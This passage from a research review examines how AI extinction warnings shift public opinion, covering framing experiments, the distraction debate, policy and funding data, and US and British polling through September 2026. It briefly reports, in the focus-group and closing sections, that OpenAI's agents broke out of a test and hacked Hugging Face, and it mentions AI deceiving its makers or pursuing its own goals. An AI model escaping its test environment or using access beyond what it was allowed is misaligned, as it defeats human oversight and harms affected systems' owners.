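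The Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction. The evidence on society is the most convincing because people answered the same question twice. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after, so readers could seem to have changed their minds only because the second set was easier to answer pessimistically.

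### A warning with a control group

The most direct test of extinction messages comes from Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted the results under a first name. A computer divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read articles explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One version covered only the dangers, another stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read none of these articles.

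The frightening article raised people's rating of existential risk the most. Even among its readers, only 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". The mixed article had the next largest effect and the hopeful one the smallest. Because the control group answered the same questions, this result does not have the Observatory's main problem.

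All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful version, but the differences between the three versions were not significant. The results therefore don't establish that hope creates greater support for regulation, as claimed in a summary on the forum where Johanna posted them. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

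Johanna also tried to identify which emotions were responsible by asking people what they had felt while reading. This part is weaker because the computer only assigned which article each person read, and people who were frightened by it may already have been more worried about AI. There was also only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles, such as their credibility, could explain part of the result. Readers did find the frightening article less credible. Johanna also advises caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

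Short arguments seem to affect concern less than whole articles do. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a casual survey that showed Americans arguments for AI risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that the average estimate rose by only 1.3% when people saw the arguments without replies. The estimates and how much they changed also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so the answer format could account for much of this small rise.

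### Hearing both sides

In theory, two opposing frames should roughly cancel out. In the 2020 experiment, support for AI averaged 2.55 when people read both sentences, which was between the averages for each sentence alone, but the differences were too small to confirm that the frames had cancelled out.

A much larger experiment has clearer results, though it concerns jobs, not extinction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group read no statement, while the others each read a statement in which a fictitious politician said that AI and automation would create jobs, destroy them, or possibly do either. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they paid it more attention than most people give a news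 story.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, more than half the effect of the pessimistic one. People also tended to move away from what they already believed. For example, those who became more concerned about job losses after reading the pessimistic or balanced statement were mostly optimists.

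Arguments about extinction may have a different effect. PulseAugur reports that in Grace's survey, when people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. If that is also true of newspaper readers, an article that quotes Bengio and then LeCun could leave some of them less worried than if they had not read it. But one informal survey of about 570 people is weak evidence, and the result must depend on how good the counterarguments were.

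An article can soften a warning by presenting the danger as real but describing ways to deal with it, or by including a sceptic's reply that casts doubt on the danger. Johanna's hopeful article took the first approach, and its readers still rated the risk higher than the control group did. Both kinds of article can be called "balanced", but they may have opposite effects on concern.

### Expert forecasts and real incidents

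Many warnings rely on what experts expect, but forecasts seem to have little effect by themselves. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI would be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that among 2,440 respondents, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs but hardly changed their views on policy.

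Only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that this date may have seemed more believable than an imminent upheaval. If so, campaigners who cite an earlier date to create urgency could lose as much from reduced credibility as they gain from the urgency. But the survey took place in March 2024, and people may find earlier dates more plausible now.

Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that a real event can persuade people who distrust the experts. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals and conservatives reacted to a script about AI risk. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The researchers then replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and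 hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

Engagious gives no figures and had no control group. The second script also changed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the hacking incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the story may well have helped, because it gives a real example of one step in the argument for extinction risk, an AI getting out of its enclosure.

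None of these studies tested what happens when people learn how much experts agree. A researcher could test this by telling one group that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, another that researchers are deeply divided, and a third nothing. Both messages would be accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* didn't test this either, because the reading passages Field gave to AI experts varied the argument and not the amount of agreement.

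### Persuading people and mobilising them

People can accept that AI might end humanity and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues, is about getting them to act. The four writers accept that AI could cause extinction, and they want the public to demand rules that would reduce the risk.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the best more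 often than as the worst, and below zero if they pick it less often.

Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains the result with three ideas from psychology:

- **Fear of death:** People defend themselves against reminders that they will die, often by dismissing the message.
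- **Exponential growth:** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- **Personal relevance:** People respond more to things they can connect with their own lives. Many have lost a job or worried about a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper acknowledges that it did not test these explanations. The first fits the other evidence poorly. Johanna's frightening article increased support for a pause and made people more likely to say they would read up on the risks or talk about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and attributes this to people's memories of Hiroshima and the Second World War. That account supports the third explanation but undermines the first, because a film about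 nuclear war also reminds viewers of death. The focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face story also supports the third explanation.

The scores are also only relative, so one theme would have ranked last even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act. No participant read an extinction message on its own and then had a chance to act. Particular wordings affected the scores too. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the whole mental health theme's score, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

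People may also be wrong about what would move them. In the same team's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The highest-scoring theme could therefore work poorly in a campaign.

Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action by asking people whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, and later giving them a link to the real petition.

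| Statement people read | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people but did not make them more willing to sign. The balanced one persuaded some people but made others less willing to sign. In the control group, which read no statement, 45% said they were willing to sign. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually did, which is a good reason to distrust any study that relies on what people say they would do. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so the effect on actual signing is unknown.

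### What is left afterwards

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for government action. With a sample of that size, they would probably have detected the full 6.7-point difference if it had lasted, but they could have missed a difference of two or three points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have drawn people's attention away from a short text about automation.

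Experiments on other political subjects suggest that persuasive effects usually fade, but not always completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. After five to ten months, the effect of talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the effect of talking to a skilled human had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect of an article might fade at least as fast, because its writer can't answer a reader's objections as a persuader can in conversation.

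The first Existential Risk Observatory study cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not test whether its own effects lasted. Johanna and Hou and colleagues also measured opinion only in the same session as the reading. Based on these studies, reading one alarming text probably raises the risk people report a few minutes later, and may increase their support for regulation or a pause. The studies don't show whether those people were still more worried a month later.

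Real warnings also usually come close together. Several came within a couple of weeks in September 2026, and people could talk about them with friends in between. Repetition might make each small effect last, or people might get used to the warnings and stop listening. An experiment could test this by sending randomly chosen people a different mix of real stories every week for several months and periodically asking them how likely they think extinction is, how much they worry about it, and where they rank it among other problems.

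## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction hypothesis holds that people who become more worried about extinction care less about present harms, but they might instead worry about both. Critics have often stated the hypothesis as fact since 2023. An experiment on 10,800 people has since found little sign of it in individual readers. Many critics are more concerned with how the warnings affect what governments, foundations and companies do, and there is much less evidence about that.

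### The argument at its strongest

Swoboda and colleagues collected press statements of the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Timnit Gebru regards extinction talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on known problems, such as biased training data and the loss of privacy. *Nature*'s editors and Melanie Mitchell have made similar arguments, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk narrative an ideological distraction from corporate surveillance and an AI investment bubble. Nick Clegg also wanted the focus on current problems when he was president of global affairs at Meta. His position complicates some critics' claim that extinction talk suits technology companies, since at least one company preferred to discuss current problems.

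The most thorough recent version of the distraction argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention. They object to setting priorities by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability and working on whatever gives the largest result, a method common in effective altruism. By this method, a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths, and vastly more if it includes everyone who might have been born later. A biased hiring program ranks far lower, however well documented the bias is. Loi and colleagues conclude that work on present and future harms cannot coexist on equal terms while powerful people reason this way.

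They also explain why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. The company's profits are safe as long as AI remains controllable, and they no longer matter if AI kills everyone. A law against discriminatory software, by contrast, could cost the company money next year.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A few prominent people could therefore draw everyone's attention to extinction risk. That is plausible, but reading about extinction might take time away from unrelated topics, such as sport, rather than from present harms.

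The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that readers care less about present harms after hearing about extinction, and the second is that institutions move money, expertise and lawmaking away from those harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, a ministry could reassign its staff to extinction risk while voters kept worrying about their jobs.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

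Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract readers from present harms in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select the most favorable results afterwards.

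Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. In the June experiment, which used all three ratings, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely, even if they had just read about catastrophe. The impact ratings were roughly equal, perhaps because some participants, like the German experts who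 rated AI's risks, scored extinction lower because they thought it unlikely.

The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
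| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
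| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results on present harms also went up, including the only clearly significant one. If anything, reading about extinction made people think slightly worse of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But in the June experiment, where more people answered the same question, the rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from the June figures suggests that any true fall in the three ten-point ratings is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points. A small distraction effect is still possible, and so is a larger one among Britons, who took part only in May. The article's title says that existential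 risk narratives "do not distract", but its text more cautiously reports no consistent evidence that they do.

The University of Zurich's press summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says people are more worried about present risks. But the study's three main ratings did not measure worry, which is different from thinking a harm is likely. The summary is still consistent with the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where messages about jobs and children moved Americans more than messages about extinction did.

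Five headlines are also very little exposure, and participants gave their ratings in the same session. Hoes and Gilardi asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text doesn't report the result, so the published findings cover opinions, not behaviour.

A more basic limit is that the experiment showed people extinction headlines without removing any other news. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits system, and readers who don't see that second story won't be worried by it. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give them all high scores. Distraction would be easier to detect if participants had to choose between the harms.

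### The case about institutions

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, cites the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think it counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Their narrower reading is better, because the participants were not allocating budgets or drafting laws.

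Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' case about institutions into explicit premises. Talk of extinction supposedly has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

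Another premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, and there they played down the risks. Companies still respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took an image generator offline because it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

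These examples show that extinction warnings haven't pushed every other issue aside, but they are too few to measure a smaller shift. Google's response to some embarrassing pictures is weak evidence of what its lobbyists discuss with officials. Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics haven't proved cause and effect, but there may still be an effect. Their co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The four premises also leave out research money and expertise, although AlgorithmWatch complains about both.

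Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudiced material from training data might reduce discrimination without helping to prevent extinction.

### What lawmakers write about

Two studies counted the AI risks that appear in American policy documents, using the same list of risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied reports from 18 state committees on AI.

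| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 (6%) | 0% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 44% |

Federal documents mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as AI that pursues its own goals, a risk central to the extinction argument, and no state report mentioned that risk. Of the federal documents that mentioned discrimination, 43% set out detailed measures against it, compared with 26% of those that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Jobs and the environment get little federal attention, but AI pursuing its own goals gets no more, so it can hardly have displaced them.

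The comparison is less reassuring if one counts weapons and mass harm as extinction risks. In federal documents, that category came up more often than discrimination, though it also includes ordinary cyberattacks that don't threaten anyone's survival.

If state officials are neglecting present harms, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause than fear of extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues found that, in their reports, state committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed the committee came from industry, and only three represented civic groups.

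Neither study tracked how attention changed over time. Perhaps discrimination would have appeared in 150 federal documents if nobody had ever warned about extinction.

News coverage raises the same difficulty. Extinction was a minor theme in the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied. *Setting the AI Agenda* examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces and found that 31 made a short-term risk part of their main argument, while 11 did so with a long-term risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, and none of theirs was about a long-term risk. AI coverage also grew so much after ChatGPT's release that editors could add stories about extinction without dropping those about fraud or bias.

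### Money and people

Both causes attract large sums. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, directed $336 million to AI safety research. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, another funder, Longview, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten foundations, including Mellon and Ford, would spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and other areas.

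These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't show which cause is better funded. But they show that major donors have kept paying for work on nearer problems through years of extinction warnings. Whether the warnings diverted any money depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy grew out of a project to find the most effective charities, so without its interest in AI safety, it might have spent the money on global health rather than on studying biased software.

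The balance could change quickly. The technology news site TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will together give about $37 billion a year in new money, across all causes. If much of that goes to preventing extinction, groups that work on present harms could lose influence even as their budgets grow.

Extinction warnings seem most likely to distract from present harms by drawing away experts, because it is harder to train more people than to fund more grants. An engineer who spends a year studying how a superintelligence might deceive its makers can't spend that year checking welfare software. AlgorithmWatch's main example comes from politics. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy programme placed a technology fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence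 that a funder worried about extinction gained access to lawmakers, but it doesn't establish which subjects the senators would have chosen without the fellow.

The same measure can sometimes address both present harms and extinction risk. An article in TIME recommends independent audits of AI companies, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system escaping human control. Noema argues that work on present problems would also reduce long-term dangers. Where such measures exist, a government can act without deciding which fear is better founded.

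### What data would decide it

Researchers have not yet tested how readers respond when extinction stories replace other stories. In such an experiment, everyone would see ten headlines, but half the participants would see three about extinction in place of three about present harms. Each person would then divide $100 among several problems, some unrelated to AI. The critics would be right about readers if the extra money for extinction came from the share for biased software, and wrong if it came from the share for road safety.

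To test whether the warnings of spring 2023 affected lawmaking, researchers could check whether fewer of the 684 federal documents dealt with discrimination afterward. The number of documents matters more than the percentage, which could fall because officials were writing more about other topics. Researchers would also need to compare the United States with countries where the warnings got less coverage, and to allow for the change of president in January 2025, since the Trump administration began dismantling its predecessor's AI policies for its own reasons.

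Finding out whether extinction warnings draw funding and expertise away from present harms would require records that are mostly private. Foundations know which applications they turned down and what they funded instead. Employment histories could show whether people who now work on extinction risk used to work on bias and privacy or came from fields unrelated to AI.

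## How public concern moved from 2023 to 2026

The best way to track public concern about AI is with a poll question repeated in the same words, but few such questions exist. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys capture only a single moment. On extinction, the most useful American series is YouGov's, which shows concern falling after the warnings of spring 2023, recovering by mid-2025 and then dividing along political lines.

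### YouGov's question since 2023

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from YouGov's (2023) survey of 20,810 adults in April, soon after the open letter asking for a pause. With a sample that large, chance should move the result by less than a point or so. When YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults in November, the share who were very concerned had barely changed, from 19% to 18%, but the share who were not at all concerned had risen from 17% to 23%. The questions asked just before this one in April probably don't explain the decline in concern, because YouGov changed them later that month and still got 46%.

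The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be due to chance. By then the first warnings were no longer new and chatbots were familiar, so people may have got used to AI, though the polls didn't test that.

The recovery is less certain. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens in June 2025, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was about the same size, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), which the six-point rise barely exceeds. The rise is more likely to be real because the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society also grew, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

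Fear for jobs probably didn't cause the rise in worry about AI ending the human race. The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while worry about human extinction grew.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their change alone adds nearly five points to the national figure. If everyone else's views were the same as in 2023, the 2026 figure would be roughly 48% to 51%, the highest in the series but not far above the 46% of April 2023.

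### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center has a longer series on the broader question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It most recently asked 3,488 adults this question between 22 and 28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks the answers down by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

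| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |

National concern jumped once, between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and the first wave of signed warnings followed. It rose by about the same amount in both parties. Since then, Democrats have become ten points more concerned and Republicans ten points less, so the national figure in the top row has barely changed.

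Most of this movement came from the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It stayed about the same among moderates in both parties.

The Pew and YouGov results agree about liberals but not about conservatives, who became less worried about AI in daily life but not about extinction. A conservative might have come to like AI at work, or to see it as an American industry worth defending, and still think a much more powerful system could go badly wrong.

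Concern was already split by party well before the warnings of September 2026. In February and March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Among liberals, the rise was 13 points.

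### Did people follow their leaders?

The obvious explanation is that voters are taking cues from political elites. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and voters can easily associate the technology with him and the billionaires around him. The timing fits for Democrats, whose figure in Pew's series was the same in August 2024 as in 2023 and rose only after Trump won the election that November. Liberals and conservatives moved while moderates didn't, which also fits, since people with strong political views tend to know better what their leaders think.

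This explanation fits Republicans less well. Their concern had already dropped from 59% to 55% by August 2024, before Trump returned to office, although a change of that size could be partly chance. If conservatives were simply following the president, their concern about extinction should have fallen too.

Democrats may also have reacted to AI itself. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. These worries could have made AI seem more dangerous in every way. But the same political cue could equally have caused them, because someone who comes to see AI as the other side's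 project will find several reasons to dislike it.

A more general explanation is that people become gloomier when they think the country is badly governed. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found that only 22% of Americans were satisfied with the state of the nation, compared with 39% of Republicans. Democrats who expect this government to mishandle most things will presumably expect it to mishandle AI too.

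Cues probably account for a good part of the split, but the polls can't show how much. Pollsters interviewed different people each year, and some of those who now call themselves liberals or Democrats may have called themselves something else in 2023.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous quantity of text. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers who could see the dangers kept working because they believed a rival would go faster if they stopped.

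The next day his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc saw the exchange as evidence of a trap: everyone involved believes in the danger, but nobody thinks they can stop alone. Much of the other coverage was about the 10% figure, especially after the BBC asked Hinton about it. Journalists also quoted sceptics such as LeCun, and Marcus published a reply.

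Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay arguing for slower development of new models. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported on 17 September that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him about pacing development. President Trump disagreed, and the Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington that called for much stronger control of AI.

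Voters who rely on cues from public figures received confusing ones that week. Conservatives heard opposing views from Trump and Bannon. Liberals who distrusted technology billionaires heard several of them agree with Sanders that AI was moving too fast, although, unlike Sanders, they did not want to ban superintelligence.

### What pollsters found afterwards

Pollsters were soon asking about the warnings, each in their own words:

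- **13–15 September:** In Public First's poll for Politico, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
- **16–18 September:** CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not to stop.
- **18–21 September:** The Economist and YouGov asked Americans how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said "very serious".
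- **Late September:** Opinium found that 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, LBC reported. Another 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted to stop altogether.
- **24–27 September:** Quinnipiac University found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
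- **Early October:** In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- **October:** ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about several risks from the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for the loss of many jobs.

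The share of people worried about humanity's survival ranges from 33% to 73% in polls taken within about a month of each other. The difference is mostly due to wording, since "high risk" is a much stronger phrase than "somewhat concerned".

There is more agreement about what to do. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025 already preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. About six in ten Americans supported a six-month pause in YouGov's 2023 poll, while 48% favoured a pause in Politico's September 2026 poll. The questions differed, but these figures show no sign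 that support for a pause has grown.

### A bipartisan result, added up

In the published figures from Politico's poll, fear of AI differed by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election. Several outlets nevertheless reported that the poll had found the same fear on the left and right. Blaze Media opened its article with this claim, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the other end of American politics, reported "little difference between Republicans and Democrats".

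| Risk of AI destroying humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| It will almost certainly do so | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% |
| **At least moderate** | **61%** | **72%** |

The totals are 11 points apart, and without the "moderate" answers they are 34% and 43%. If the sample had about 700 voters in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than five or six points. The result may have looked bipartisan because the top row is identical for both groups.

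Most Harris voters and most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk, but they disagree more about the remedy. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

The totals also imply that Americans who voted for neither candidate were less likely than Trump or Harris voters to see at least a moderate risk. The figure was 63% nationally, 61% among Trump voters and 72% among Harris voters, so it was probably in the fifties among the rest. On the pause, 22% of the whole sample didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters, so something like a third of the rest must have been unsure. Headlines about left and right omitted this large undecided group.

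### Whether the warnings raised concern

Pollsters can show that the September warnings frightened people only if they asked the same question shortly before the warnings. Most of the polls above have no such earlier figure. Politico's 63% could be the result of Coxon's resignation, or it could have been the same in August.

Quinnipiac had asked one of its questions before. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, after more than two weeks of warnings, 53% did. This is some of the best before-and-after evidence available, and it shows no rise. It doesn't settle whether the warnings increased concern about extinction, since a person can become afraid of extinction and still expect AI to be harmless in daily life. But it is evidence against the idea that the warnings turned Americans against AI in general.

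In Britain, YouGov had a longer record to draw on. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's announcement, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 2% could choose either answer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article on the same week's warnings, reported that worry had grown. But when months separate two polls, a rise doesn't show which event in between caused it.

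In earlier British polls, the level of concern depended heavily on the question. In 2023, YouGov found a 10-point increase in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI had risen by 20 points in a year, to 64%. Yet in YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during that autumn's AI Safety Summit, only 18% said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, essentially unchanged from YouGov's previous poll on the question. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. The warnings of 2023 may have persuaded more Britons to count AI among the top threats to human survival without making that threat their first thought about AI.

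Much else was also happening in 2026 that could have raised concern:

- OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only two months before the warnings.
- AI was advancing quickly, most visibly in mathematics.
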